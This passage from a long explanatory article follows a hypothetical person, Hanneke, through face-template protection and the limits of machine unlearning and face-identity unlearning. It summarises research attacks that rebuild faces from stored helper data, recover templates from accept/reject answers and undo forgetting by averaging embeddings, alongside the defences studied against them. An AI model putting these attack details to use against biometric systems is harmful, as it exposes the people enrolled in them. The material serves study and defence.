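In a follow-up, *Is it Possible to Generate Irreversible PolyProtected Templates from Face Embeddings*, Krivokuća Hahn, Maceiras and Marcel (2026) showed that an operator can find good keys in advance using random numbers in place of faces, which removes the wait at enrolment. The paper mainly addresses a conflict between unlinkable templates and aid agencies' need to notice when somebody enrols twice to collect aid twice. Agencies can't detect this when each enrolment has its own key. The team therefore tried a single key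 for everyone, and the templates remained hard to invert. But an agency that does this cannot reissue one person's template under a new key without dropping that person from the check for duplicates. If the key leaks, the agency has to replace everybody's template.

### Helper data that give the face away

A fuzzy extractor stores its helper data openly because it is supposed to be secure even if everyone can read that data. Prabhakar and colleagues tested whether this is true for face embeddings. To see what the helper data can reveal, suppose that one entry of Hanneke's embedding, scaled up, is 37 and that the scheme rounds to multiples of 10. It stores the offset to the nearest multiple, which is 3, and a hash of the entry. If tomorrow's reading is 36, the system adds 3, rounds 39 to 40 and subtracts 3 to get 37 again. But anyone who reads the offset knows that the entry could be 27 or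 37 and could not be 31. Across hundreds of entries, the offsets narrow down which face it is, especially for someone who knows what face embeddings usually look like.

The team trained an image generator on protected records from 9,177 people and then gave it the stored data of 1,000 other people from each of three photograph collections. The faces it rebuilt matched the originals for 61.4% to 99.8% of these people, depending on the scheme and the collection. Earlier attacks on one of the schemes had succeeded in at most 5.5% of cases, but the new attack succeeded in 66.5%.

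Their replacement, Snapper-FE, rounds first and stores only a hash of the result, with no offset. The same attack then matched 0.4% to 1.1% of faces, no better than guessing. Without the offset, however, a reading of 34 rounds to 30 instead of 40 and fails. To compensate, the scheme splits the embedding into 21 blocks and accepts a person if four of them match. On one collection, the true match rate fell from 91.1% to 83.5%, and the false match rate rose from 0.6% to 4.0%, which is 400 times the maximum that NIST permits. Taking a majority vote over several photographs brought the false match rate below 2%. Snapper-FE would keep a thief from turning the shelter's stolen gallery into pictures, but it would be a poor way to control who enters the shelter. Its security proof also assumes that each block of the embedding is hard to predict, which the team has not yet measured for real faces.

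### What a yes or no reveals

An attacker can recover a template even when homomorphic encryption keeps the server from seeing it unencrypted. Newer systems release only whether the comparison passed, not the score, but *How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?* (Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman, 2026) showed that these answers are enough, whatever encryption protects the template.

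A door with a threshold of 0.5 accepts every embedding within 60 degrees of the stored one. Hanneke's template at the door, (0.6, 0.8), points at about 53 degrees, so the door accepts directions from about −7 to 113 degrees. Somebody who finds both ends of that range can recover the template by taking the midpoint, 53 degrees. With 512 numbers, the accepted directions form a cap on a high-dimensional sphere with the template at its centre, and the attacker needs about 512 points on the cap's edge instead of two. Encryption cannot hide the edge, because moving it would make the system accept or refuse the wrong people.

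For a system that compares embeddings by cosine, the average number of answers the attacker needs is:

1/FMR + P × d

The first term is the number of attempts before the system mistakenly accepts a stranger's face, which gives the attacker a starting point. In the second term, d is the number of entries in the embedding and P is the number of answers used to locate each edge point. At a false match rate of 0.1%, with P = 20 and d = 512, the total is 1,000 + 10,240 = 11,240 answers. At the 1 in 10,000 that Hanneke's door uses, it is 20,240, so a threshold ten times stricter less than doubles the number of answers needed. Knowing what faces look like makes a much bigger difference. When the team used a pretrained face generator to restrict the search to embeddings that a real face could produce, about 2,000 answers were enough.

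Rahimi and colleagues tested the full method on 300 people from each of two photograph collections, with two recognition networks and false match rates of 1% and 0.1%. Depending on the setting, they recovered 97.6% to 100% of the templates with an error below 1% of the acceptance threshold. Averaging the strangers' faces that the system accepted was that accurate for at most 4% of people. In *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results*, a 2025 conference paper, the same team turned recovered templates into pictures, which the system accepted more than 98% of the time.

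All this assumes that the attacker can run the same recognition network and submit any list of numbers as if it came from the camera. A stranger standing at Hanneke's door cannot do that, but somebody who controls the camera's software or breaks into its connection to the server can. Changing the encryption key does not interrupt the attack, because the new ciphertext contains the same embedding and the door accepts the same directions. Answers collected before the reissue therefore remain useful.

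### What the defences restore

The simplest defence is to limit attempts. At 20 attempts a day against one enrolled person, collecting 11,240 answers takes 562 days and collecting 2,000 takes 100. The operator has to count attempts per person rather than per token, because otherwise each reissue would reset the count while the embedding stayed the same. It also has to hide the scores, because at that rate an attacker would need only five days to collect the 100 scores that Kim and colleagues used. Even so, they point out that an insider may see the raw scores. Rahimi and colleagues also suggest watching for series of attempts that home in on the edge and adding some randomness to the threshold, but they did not test a system that detects such series.

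Kim and colleagues tried a different defence, a network that arranges faces differently from public networks. Their attack succeeded against it 0.13% of the time at a false match rate of 1 in a million, compared with 33% to 89% for ordinary networks whose inner workings they had not seen. The defence works against attackers who use a free network as a stand-in for the real one, but not against someone who has a copy of the real one.

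Liveness checks try to confirm that a living person is in front of the camera. They can stop a rebuilt face shown on paper or a screen, but not reliably. Prabhakar and colleagues cite reports from 2023 and 2026 that a printed photograph could unlock many smartphones. Liveness checks also do not help against data sent to the server without passing through the camera. To block that, the operator needs a trusted sensor that signs each reading so the server can refuse anything else. As long as nobody extracts the signing key, the assumption behind the accept-or-reject attack no longer holds, because an attacker would have to present physical faces and could not choose their embeddings precisely.

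On-device matching keeps the template and the comparison on the person's own phone, so thieves have no central gallery to copy and no server to query. But someone who steals the phone may get the template, the key and unlimited attempts at a match, unless the phone's hardware prevents it. On-device matching also cannot replace a gallery search, because an aid agency cannot use a phone that holds one template to check whether a newcomer has enrolled before.

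Together these measures can make the accept-or-reject attack impractical, and they give a reissue a good chance of shutting out thieves who have only a protected template. In Hanneke's case, however, the employer has to assume that an attacker can already compute her embedding. A key on her badge and a camera that accepts only a living face keep that attacker out, but only the key can be reissued.

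## What is guaranteed when a person's data are removed from a trained model?

The developer copied Hanneke's forty photographs and used them, along with everybody else's, to adjust the weights of its two models. It has no template to cancel or key to change, but she can ask for influence removal, meaning a model that behaves as if the developer had never trained on her photographs. Researchers had to define "as if" before anyone could tell whether a developer had done this.

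Developers usually start training from random weights and present the examples in random order, so two runs on the same photographs produce different models. Bogen and colleagues point out that these models may also answer the same prompt quite differently. Comparing the weights of an altered model with those of one retrained model therefore proves little. The definitions instead compare all the models that each procedure could have produced, and how likely each one was.

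### The definition

Call the full training set D, the forget set F and the retain set R, which is D without F. Here F is Hanneke's forty photographs. The developer trained its model on D. An unlearning procedure takes that model and changes it, giving a model Θ′. Training from scratch on R gives the retrained reference, Θ_R. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, call unlearning exact if Θ′ and Θ_R have the same probability distribution, so that every possible model is equally likely to come out of either procedure. A weaker and more common guarantee allows a small difference. For every set S of possible models:

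Pr[Θ′ in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[Θ_R in S] + δ

Pr[Θ_R in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[Θ′ in S] + δ

S can be any set of models, such as all those that give one of the running club's photographs an unusually high score. Epsilon (ε) limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and delta (δ) is a small allowance for exceptions. Setting both to zero gives exact unlearning again.

Suppose that ε is 1 and δ is 1 in 100,000, and that retraining would produce a model in S 1% of the time. The unlearning procedure must then produce one between 0.37% and 2.7% of the time. This also limits membership inference. If a test would wrongly output IN for 1% of retrained models, it can output IN for at most 2.7% of unlearned ones, so its result gives very little evidence about whether Hanneke's photographs were ever in the training data.

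Some guarantees instead compare the unlearned model with the output of any procedure that never uses F. In *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025) choose a procedure that retrains without F and then applies the same unlearning steps to the retrained model. If those steps reduce accuracy, they reduce it equally in both models, and the guarantee still holds. A developer could satisfy this version perfectly by answering every removal request with a model whose weights are all zero. Dolgova and Stich (2026) therefore warn, in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, that such a certificate does not ensure that the model is useful.

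### Retraining, in full or in parts

Retraining from scratch on R meets the definition with ε and δ at zero. This is expensive for large models. A developer can reduce the cost by collecting requests and retraining for all of them at once, but then Hanneke has to wait.

The guarantee also covers only the photographs that the developer lists. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a deletion request should cover family photographs, or pictures in which the person appears in the background. If the developer finds 35 of the 40 photographs, retraining exactly removes the influence of those 35, but the new model is still trained on the other five.

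Bourtoule and colleagues proposed an exact method that needs less computation in *Machine Unlearning* (2019). SISA, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training, splits the data into shards and trains a separate model on each. The models exchange nothing during training, and the system combines their answers, for example by a vote. When somebody asks for removal, the developer retrains only the model whose shard held the data. Each shard is also divided into slices, which the developer adds to the training data one at a time, saving the model before each addition. If Hanneke's photographs are in the seventh slice, training can resume from the model saved just before that slice was added. The developer has to discard the copies saved later, because they were also trained on her photographs.

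With 20 shards, one request means retraining a twentieth of the system, but the reduction in work shrinks quickly as requests accumulate. Each random request misses a given shard with probability 0.95, so after 20 requests the chance that a shard is untouched is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%. The developer has to retrain the other 64% or so. If the developer scattered Hanneke's forty photographs at random, removing them would mean retraining about 87% of the shards. The developer should instead assign shards by person, so that all forty are in one shard.

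For SISA to be exact, people must also decide to leave without reference to the models the developer has released, a condition that Gupta and colleagues examined in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021). Suppose the released models somehow reveal who is in shard 3, and everyone in it asks to leave. Shard 3 is now empty, whereas a fresh random split of the remaining people would almost never leave a shard empty, so the system no longer looks like a retrained one. The paper gives a general method for extending removal guarantees to requests that depend on the released models. Developers can apply it to sharded training if they choose the shards independently of one another. Such requests are realistic, since someone like Hanneke may ask to leave because she found that the model recognised her.

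Sharding reduces accuracy because each model trains on a small part of the data. It also requires storing all the saved copies, and a developer cannot apply it to a model already trained in the ordinary way. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes the overhead as prohibitive for large language models.

### Certificates for simple models

Developers can remove a person's data from some models exactly, without retraining. For example, ridge regression is a standard way to fit a model that predicts a number y by multiplying a single feature x by a weight. It sets the weight to the sum of all x × y, divided by the sum of all x² plus a small constant that keeps the weight from growing too large. Suppose the constant is 1 and the training data are (1, 2), (2, 3) and Hanneke's record, (2, 6). The weight is then 20/10, or 2. To remove Hanneke's record, the developer subtracts her 12 from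 20 and her 4 from 10. The new weight is 8/6, or about 1.33, exactly what retraining on the other two records would give.

Logistic regression, which sorts inputs into classes, has no such totals to subtract. But its loss, the measure of error that training reduces, is convex, or bowl-shaped, and with a penalty on large weights it has a single lowest point. Removing a record moves that point. In *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (2019), Guo and colleagues estimate the movement with one update, bound the error of the estimate, and use random noise to hide that error. They prove their guarantee for linear models of this type. A later version of the guarantee, in *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025), limits how many records can be removed and can fail on a small share of possible datasets, so it holds only if the developer's dataset is not one of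 those exceptions.

These proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. In the ridge example, if a developer stores rounded sums, they will drift a little further from the true sums with each deletion. The model can then fit the stored sums perfectly and still differ from the retrained reference. *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this on ridge models that use the frozen outputs of larger networks as their features. In a stress test, a check against the stored sums approved nearly all the models that were too far from the retrained reference. The paper's own check, which also bounds the accumulated rounding error, approved none of them, but it initially approved only 4,838 of the 7,293 models that were close enough. The paper also found that no model saved in BF16, a 16-bit number format, could meet the tolerance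 it had set, however carefully the developer computed the model.

### Certificates for neural networks

The loss of a neural network has many low points, and where training ends depends on the path it took. Earlier certificates for such models required the loss to be smooth, and most also required a known limit on how sharply it can curve. Koloskova and colleagues say that this limit is impractical to compute for modern networks. Their own method makes no assumption about the loss. It first shrinks the weights, if necessary, so that their overall length is at most C₀. Any two models are then at most 2C₀ apart, including one that trained on Hanneke's photographs and one that did not. The method next takes T training steps on the retain set only, limiting the gradient that drives each step to length C₁ and adding random noise to every weight. The noise gradually hides which model the process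 started from. The noise variance that is sufficient for the guarantee is:

σ² = 9 × log(1/δ) × (C₀ + C₁γT)² / (ε² × T)

Here γ is the learning rate, which sets the step size. Halving ε doubles the typical noise, σ. The developer can then train normally on the retain set without weakening the guarantee, because that training uses none of Hanneke's data.

The difficulty is that every weight receives noise, so the total grows with the size of the network. In one test on a network of about 20,000 weights, the weight vector started with a length of at most 20. Each step added noise with σ = 0.25 per weight, which has a total length of about 0.25 × √20,000, or 35. Accuracy fell to almost zero during the 30 noisy steps, then recovered quickly with normal training. With a billion weights, the same σ would produce noise of length about 7,900.

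In these tests, the team removed a random tenth of the data, with ε set to 1 and δ to 1 in 100,000. On a ten-category image task, the small network reached 40% accuracy after 10 passes through the data, compared with 18 passes for retraining, and 50% after 23 passes, compared with 30. A larger network that had already trained on public images needed 32 passes to reach 60% on a harder task of 100 categories, compared with 34 for retraining. The team altered only the last few layers of that network. The certificate covers the whole model because the frozen layers were trained on public data that the removal request didn't cover. If those layers had trained on Hanneke's pictures, the influence of the pictures would remain.

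Dolgova and Stich applied the same method to ViT-Tiny, a small, more modern image network. Accuracy fell from 88% to below 20%, and 300 further steps of normal training did not restore it. They also explain why it is hard for a method with this kind of guarantee to be both accurate and fast. The guarantee has to hold for any starting model, including one with random weights. If 1,000 steps were enough to turn the developer's trained model into an accurate unlearned one, the same 1,000 steps would also produce a nearly equally accurate model from random weights. Unlearning would then be no faster than training from scratch.

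Their remedy adds noise to one block of weights at a time and replaces the worst-case distance, 2C₀, with the likely distance between the original model and the retrained one. This greatly reduced the loss of accuracy on two image tasks. But the team has not proved its estimate of that distance, so the certificate holds only if the estimate is right.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of the field, describes certified methods that remove a feature instead of a person. The developer shuffles the feature's values across the records and continues training the model on the shuffled data. A housing association could do this with dates of birth, but it would remove their effect for every tenant, including those who never asked for this.

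### Limiting influence in advance

Differential privacy limits each record's influence before anybody asks for removal. A training procedure has this property if the probability of any result changes by a factor of at most e^ε between any two datasets that differ in one record. Versions with a δ add the same small allowance as before. Developers usually achieve it by limiting how far each example can move the weights at each step and adding noise. Because the limit covers every possible record, it already applies to Hanneke's photographs when she writes to the developer, and no later processing of the model can undo it. But as Xu and colleagues note, differential privacy does not carry out a removal request. The model does not change, and the photographs remain on the developer's disks.

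The strength of the guarantee depends on whether it protects single photographs or all of a person's photographs together. If the procedure protects single photographs with ε = 0.1, one photograph changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^0.1, or 1.11. For a person with 50 photographs in the dataset, ε is 50 times larger, or 5, and the factor can be as high as e^5, or about 148. A membership test that wrongly flags one absent person in 1,000 could then correctly identify up to 15% of the people who were present, compared with 0.11% for a single photograph. For Hanneke's forty photographs, ε is 4 and the factor is at most about 55.

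Delta grows even faster. According to Koloskova and colleagues, if one record has a guarantee of ε and δ, k records have a guarantee of kε and k × e^(kε) × δ. If each photograph has a δ of 1 in 100,000, the person with 50 has a δ of 0.074, or about 7%. To give that person an ε of 0.1, the developer would need an ε of 0.002 per photograph and far more noise. When Koloskova and colleagues used differential privacy to protect a whole forget set on the 100-category task, accuracy never exceeded 20%, even with ε relaxed to 50. A stated ε is therefore of little use to Hanneke unless the developer also says whether it applies to a photograph or to a person.

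*Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* (Domingo-Ferrer, Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) combines protecting data in advance with responding to removal requests. The developer first makes a protected copy of the data, for instance by randomly swapping identifying details among groups of at least five similar people, so that nobody can link a record to its owner with more than a one-in-five chance. The developer trains a base model on this copy, then continues training on the original data to recover accuracy. When Hanneke asks for removal, the developer returns to the base model and continues training it on everyone else's original data. Her data then influence the model only through the protected copy. This falls short of influence removal, but Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues argue that it is legally sufficient because data protection law no longer treats properly anonymised data as personal.

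### Methods without a bound

Most methods that developers can afford for large models come with no such guarantee. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to increase the model's error on the forget set. Preference methods, such as negative preference optimisation, treat the forget set's answers as undesirable and train the model to be less likely to give them. Distillation trains a new model to imitate the altered model's outputs, in the hope that information the altered model no longer reveals will not carry over. The blog post *Bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning* argues that distillation also suits developers' economic incentives.

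Gradient ascent has no built-in stopping point, as the ridge example shows. Hanneke's record was (2, 6), the weight was 2, and retraining gave 1.33. With a step size of 0.05, gradient ascent moves the weight to 1.6, then 1.04, then 0.26, passing the retrained value on the second step. A developer could stop at 1.33 only by already knowing the retrained value, which would make gradient ascent unnecessary.

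Stopping too late can also expose her. If the model does much worse on Hanneke's photographs than on strangers' photographs, an observer can infer that somebody asked for hers to be removed. Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025), in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, call this a Streisand effect, because trying to hide something can draw attention to it.

Developers can add a second goal, such as keeping the error on the retain set low, and can test the result. Such tests may show that the model no longer gives certain answers, but they do not bound how far its distribution is from that of Θ_R. Distillation also lacks such a bound, since nobody has limited how much of the forget set's influence reaches the new model through the old one's outputs. Yoon and colleagues classify gradient ascent and preference methods as output suppression, and report that rephrased questions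 or a little further training often bring back the supposedly forgotten content.

### Removal, suppression and the law

Even a method that works perfectly may not do what a person or a court wants. Bogen and colleagues argue that removing data from a model, suppressing its outputs and meeting a legal duty are different goals, which people confuse because they call all three unlearning. A model retrained without a phone number can still produce that number, because it has learned what phone numbers look like. The image generator CommonCanvas was trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, yet it can draw something close to Mickey Mouse because some of those pictures were personal snapshots of the character. Removing more data would make such outputs less likely, but nobody can say in advance how much is enough, and each further removal also takes out material that nobody objected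 to.

On their account, the legal duty depends on the reason for the request. If Hanneke objects that the developer used her photographs without consent, removing their influence may settle the complaint, even if the model can still infer things about her from other people's data. If she wants to stop people from finding her date of birth, removal may achieve nothing, but a filter might help. Bogen and colleagues add that lawyers still dispute how the European right to erasure applies to trained models.

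Yoon and colleagues accept most of this but defend retraining as the standard. They argue that if a fact also appears in data the developer may lawfully use, a correctly unlearned model should still be able to produce it. In their view, a requirement that the model withhold the fact anyway is a policy on outputs and should be called that. They would reserve "machine unlearning" for claims that a developer can check against a retrained model or a stated substitute, such as the last version saved before training on F began.

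Marino and colleagues agree that output filters are a separate matter, but they want researchers and lawmakers to keep developing unlearning because it could help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, for example by removing the effects of mislabelled or poisoned data. This use differs from Hanneke's. To correct a model's errors, it may be enough to remove some of the bad data, without any privacy guarantee.

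Hutson, Whitney and Conrad, in *Forget Me Not?*, a 2026 law review article, go further than Yoon and colleagues in doubting the standard. They say that a model can match the retrained reference and still contain patterns that shape how it represents a person or help others to identify them. They therefore treat unlearning as a partial remedy, and suggest exact or certified methods for legally significant requests and lighter filters for everyday use. In a 2025 roundtable summary, the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) likewise says that each technique's effectiveness depends on the policy goal.

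The disagreement is mostly about what a person is entitled to. Yoon and colleagues' standard suits a claim about how data are used, and it gives the developer something definite to prove, though outsiders may struggle to check it. Hutson and colleagues start from a person's control over how others know them, which comparison with a retrained model cannot measure. The difference is especially large for unchangeable attributes, because the same face or date of birth will keep appearing in other data.

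Suppose that retraining without Hanneke's photographs would produce a face model that matches two new pictures of her in 96% of training runs, which is plausible because such models recognise people they never trained on. Exact unlearning must then also produce a model that matches her 96% of the time. With ε at 1 and δ at 1 in 100,000, the model may fail to match her in at most 2.72 × 4% of runs, or about 11%, so it must still recognise her in at least 89%. A stronger certificate, with smaller ε and δ, would require a rate closer to 96%. Similarly, if her date of birth also appears on a race results page in the retain set, and retrained question-answering models would output it, then exact unlearning requires the developer's model to output it just as often.

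## Can a face recognition model stop recognising one person?

The 96% assumed in that example is close to what researchers have measured. Öztürk and colleagues trained a face network on 100,000 people and tested it on people outside that group, using pairs of photographs from separate occasions. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, the network matched 91.2% of the pairs. If the developer retrained its face model without Hanneke's forty photographs, she would be in the same position as the people in that test, so the model would probably still match her about nine times out of ten.

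Taking one person out of a training set of 100,000 hardly changes what the encoder, the part of the network that computes embeddings, learns. During training, the network has a fixed list of people, each with a direction in the space of embeddings. Training rewards the network for placing every photograph close to its own person's direction and away from all the others. To do this for 100,000 people, the encoder has to learn what distinguishes faces in general. The developer then discards the list and keeps only the encoder, which also works on people who were not on the list. Researchers call this open-set recognition, as opposed to closed-set classification, where the only possible answers are the people on the list.

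Being in the training data does make a person somewhat easier to recognise. Öztürk and colleagues also searched a gallery of 53,000 people, with the threshold set so that only 1 in 10,000 searches for somebody outside the gallery returned a name. The searches found the right person 90.2% of the time for people from the training data and 74.4% of the time for other enrolled people. Retraining might therefore make Hanneke harder to find in a very large gallery, but it would not hide her. The same is true of systems that follow people from camera to camera. In *Forget the Data, Keep the Capability*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) report that a model retrained without one person still ranked another image of that person first 96.8% of the time.

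### Removing the entry or altering the encoder

An operator who wants to stop recognising Hanneke can delete her from the gallery or change the encoder. Deleting her entry stops searches from returning her, but the encoder is unchanged, so any operator who has it can enrol her again from a new photograph and recognise her as well as before.

In January 2021 Hamburg's data protection authority provisionally asked Clearview AI, a US company that makes photographs from the web searchable by face, to delete one man's numerical biometric profile. According to *Clearview AI deemed illegal in the EU, but only partial deletion ordered* (2021), a report by noyb, the privacy group that supported his complaint, the request did not cover the photographs of him. Clearview could compute the profile again from the photographs still on its servers.

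PimEyes, a face search engine open to the public, offers an opt-out. Biometric Update's *PimEyes owner insists on ethical use of facial recognition search site* describes a user who received an email saying the company had removed the results containing her face. Her pictures still appeared weeks later, because the opt-out blocks only photographs that closely resemble the submitted ones.

Unlinking means altering the encoder. If it works, the operator can enrol Hanneke again and still not find her, because the altered encoder gives her next photograph an embedding far from her new template. In tests by Öztürk and colleagues, the best methods reduced the share of successful searches from 67.6% to about 2%, even though the team built the gallery entries afterwards from photographs it had not used to alter the encoder. Another operator with a different encoder, or a copy of the old one, would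 recognise her as before. When the first operator moves to a newer encoder, it has to repeat the alteration, so it must either keep her photographs or ask for them again.

### Weak and strong forgetting

Suppose two of Hanneke's photographs scored 0.7 against each other before the alteration and score 0.35 after it. With a threshold of 0.5, the system no longer links them. Öztürk and colleagues call it weak forgetting when every pair of a person's photographs from separate occasions scores below the threshold, while everyone else's scores stay on the correct side of it.

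But photographs of two strangers usually score close to 0 and very rarely reach 0.35. Anyone who sees a raw score of 0.35 could therefore guess that both photographs show the same person, and that the operator has tried to forget her. Strong forgetting removes this clue by requiring scores between photographs of the forgotten person to have the same distribution as scores between strangers.

The team measured how close a method comes to strong forgetting by calculating how far the scores would have to move, on average, to turn the same-person distribution into the stranger distribution. This distance was 0.48 on the cosine scale before the alteration, and strong forgetting would bring it to 0.

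### Scattering a person's photographs

Each method continues to train the encoder on two goals at once. One is the ordinary goal for the 100,000 training people, which is meant to keep recognition working for everybody else. The other is to scatter the photographs of the people to be forgotten.

*Face Identity Unlearning for Retrieval via Embedding Dispersion* (Zakharov, 2025) introduced the dispersion loss, which penalises any two photographs of one person for having similar embeddings. The penalty is the cosine score plus a margin, or zero if that sum is negative. Öztürk and colleagues used a margin of 0.35, so Hanneke's two photographs from the door example, which score 0.96, incur a penalty of 1.31. The penalty disappears only when the score falls to −0.35. Four or more embeddings cannot all score that low with one another, so training keeps pushing them apart. Hard dispersion applies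 the penalty only to each photograph's closest match, since one close match is enough to find somebody. Centroid push, a variant that needs less computation, moves every photograph's embedding away from the person's average embedding.

The other two methods give each photograph of Hanneke its own direction. Extended CosFace treats every photograph as a different person and lets training find the directions. The fixed-target loss, which the team calls an orthonormal frame, uses directions chosen before training starts, almost at right angles to one another and to the directions of the training people. If one photograph's target is (1, 0) and another's is (0, 1), the two photographs score 0 once they reach their targets, which is a typical score for strangers.

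The team tested these methods on WebFace4M, a collection of about 4.2 million photographs of 205,990 people. It chose 1,000 people who were not in the encoder's training data, used 80% of each person's photographs to alter the encoder, and kept the rest for testing. The test set had about six photographs per person, which implies that the team used roughly 25 per person to alter the encoder. The table shows the percentage of correct matches at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, and the percentage of correct searches at the threshold described above.

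| Method | Forgotten people: two photographs used in the alteration | Forgotten people: two new photographs | Searches for forgotten people, enrolled again | Searches for others in the training data | Searches for others outside the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original encoder | 91.2 | 91.2 | 67.6 | 90.2 | 74.4 |
| Dispersion | 16.5 | 21.6 | 4.1 | 94.6 | 62.2 |
| Hard dispersion | 9.7 | 12.8 | 1.9 | 93.3 | 64.9 |
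| Centroid push | 42.3 | 48.5 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Extended CosFace | 0.1 | 23.2 | 7.3 | 95.1 | 68.3 |
| Fixed targets | 0.0 | 10.6 | 2.0 | 69.4 | 55.3 |

Only the fixed-target loss achieved strong forgetting, and only when a comparison included a photograph used in the alteration. Between two such photographs, the distance from the stranger scores fell from 0.48 to 0.006. Between two new photographs it was 0.110, about the same as for hard dispersion, so the forgetting was weak. A new surveillance image of Hanneke would therefore almost never match one of the pictures she handed over, but two new surveillance images of her would still match about one time in ten. At a looser threshold, with a false match rate of 1 in 100, the altered encoder matched 38% of new pairs, so an investigator who lowered the threshold to get more leads would often link new images of her.

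The fixed-target loss also makes the system worse at finding other people. The share of successful searches fell from 90.2% to 69.4% for people in the training data and from 74.4% to 55.3% for people outside it. The second drop matters more for an employer or a police force, whose galleries consist mostly of people outside the training data. Hard dispersion does not seem to hurt searches for people in the training data, perhaps because they benefit from the additional training, but the success rate for everyone else fell by almost ten percentage points.

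The drop in successful searches depends on the type of network. On ViT-B, a larger and more modern encoder, the fixed-target loss reduced successful searches only from 100.0% to 98.2% for the training people and from 70.2% to 69.9% for the others, and forgetting worked about as well. Hard dispersion caused a larger drop there, from 100.0% to 87.5% for the training people.

The number of people forgotten also matters. When the team made the original network forget 5,000 people, the fixed-target loss reduced matches between new photographs to 4.2%, but successful searches for the training people fell to 44.7%. With hard dispersion, 11.8% of new pairs still matched, but successful searches stayed at 91.2%. Öztürk and colleagues recommend hard dispersion where falling below the threshold is enough. They do not know what would happen if a much larger share of the population asked to be forgotten.

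Centroid push shows how making a model forget a few people can disable search for everyone. The forgotten people stayed in the gallery, and their scattered templates scored highly against strangers' photographs. To keep the rate of false identifications at 1 in 10,000, the team had to raise the threshold so high that no search for anybody else succeeded. An operator that alters its encoder therefore has a second reason to delete the forgotten people's gallery entries.

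The dispersion methods can also harm the people who asked to be forgotten. After hard dispersion, photographs of two different forgotten people matched in 1.2% of comparisons when the photographs had been used in the alteration, which is 120 times the intended rate. For new photographs, the rate was 0.2%, or 20 times the intended rate. Hanneke could ask to be unlinked and become more likely to be mistaken for someone else on the list. The fixed-target loss did not have this effect.

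### Why earlier results looked better or worse

Zakharov's own experiments were much smaller, trying to make the model forget ten people at a time and using about 15 photographs of each to alter it. They show why methods from closed-set classification fail here. One such method, random labelling, trains the model to give wrong names for a person's photographs. The model's accuracy in naming the forgotten people fell from 98.2% to zero, but it still placed their photographs exactly as close together as before. In a search among 75,000 additional pictures, the nearest picture to a forgotten person's photograph still showed that person 98.2% of the time.

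Zakharov measured search results in two ways. Mean average precision measures how near the top of the results all of a person's pictures appear, and hard dispersion cut it from 88.4% to 11.5%. Rank-1 accuracy, the share of searches in which the top result is the right person, fell only from 98.2% to 56.3%. Hanneke should worry more about rank-1 accuracy, because somebody who wants her name needs only one correct result. Zakharov attributes the remaining matches partly to near-duplicate pictures. Öztürk and colleagues explain that the difference between two embeddings cannot exceed a fixed multiple of the difference between the two pictures, so an encoder has great difficulty separating near-duplicates. They therefore kept only one picture from each occasion.

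Zakharov also found that the method worked better on some people than on others, and that the number of photographs did not explain the difference. Hanneke therefore can't tell from an average over a thousand people how well it would work for her.

*CURE* (Shivam, Najafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) addresses cases where an operator may not know which photographs show the same person. The method sorts the embeddings of the photographs to be forgotten into groups by similarity, then trains the encoder to move each photograph towards the group farthest from its own. The researchers tested it with 1,222 people to forget and 9,350 to keep. Accuracy in naming the people to be forgotten fell from 80.9% to 6.9%, but accuracy for the others also fell, from 87.1% to 47.3%. In a standard test of whether two photographs show the same person, using people from a separate collection, the altered encoder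 was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 98.0% before.

As with random labelling, a model that can no longer name somebody may still match two pictures of them. When Öztürk and colleagues tested CURE on matching, it reduced matches between new photographs of forgotten people from 91.2% to 25.6%, but successful searches for people in the training set fell from 90.2% to 13.7%. The team gave every method the same amount of training and did not use CURE's published settings, so a better-tuned version might do less damage. NegGrad+, a general unlearning method that combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set, left the encoder matching 99.8% of the pairs it was supposed to forget.

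### How a forgotten face can return

Someone who knows which pictures show Hanneke can undo part of the forgetting by averaging the pictures' embeddings. Suppose that after the alteration each embedding consists of a part shared by all her photographs, with length 0.6, and a part unique to that photograph, with length 0.8, at right angles to the shared part and to the other unique parts. Two photographs then score 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 against each other, which is below the threshold of 0.5. Averaging forty embeddings leaves the shared part at 0.6 but shrinks the unique part to about 0.13, because the unique parts point in different directions. After the average is scaled back to length one, a new photograph scores about 0.59 against it, which is above the threshold, so the door opens.

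Öztürk and colleagues found this effect with every method they examined closely. At a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, with extended CosFace, 12% of new photographs matched a single old one, but 95% matched the average of the person's old ones. With the fixed-target loss, the figures were 1% and 27%. The team concludes that operators must also delete templates from old galleries, because a gallery records which pictures belong together.

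Searches in the large gallery mostly failed even though all its templates were averages. The threshold there is far stricter. It corresponds to a false match rate of about 1 in 530 million under NIST's rule of multiplying the false match rate by the size of the gallery. Averaging is therefore more useful for checking a suspicion that a new picture shows Hanneke than for searching for an unknown face among thousands.

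The alteration also changes the scores of people nobody asked the model to forget. Öztürk and colleagues measure this footprint by adding up how far the scores for same-person and different-person comparisons have moved among people in the training set. With 1,000 people forgotten, the footprint was 0.015 for hard dispersion and 0.10 for the fixed-target loss. With 5,000 forgotten, the fixed-target footprint grew to 0.24. Anyone who knows the original score distributions can compare them with those of the current encoder and infer that somebody has altered it, even without knowing who was forgotten.

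Photographs known to show Hanneke are enough to find out whether she is on the list. The original encoder fails to match two pictures of the same person in 8.8% of cases, but after the fixed-target alteration it fails in 89.4% of cases for new pictures of a forgotten person. One failed match therefore raises the odds that she is on the list about tenfold, and three failures with separate pairs of photographs raise them about a thousandfold. Strong forgetting would not prevent this, because it hides her only from people who do not already know that the pictures show the same person.

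### The photographs that forgetting requires

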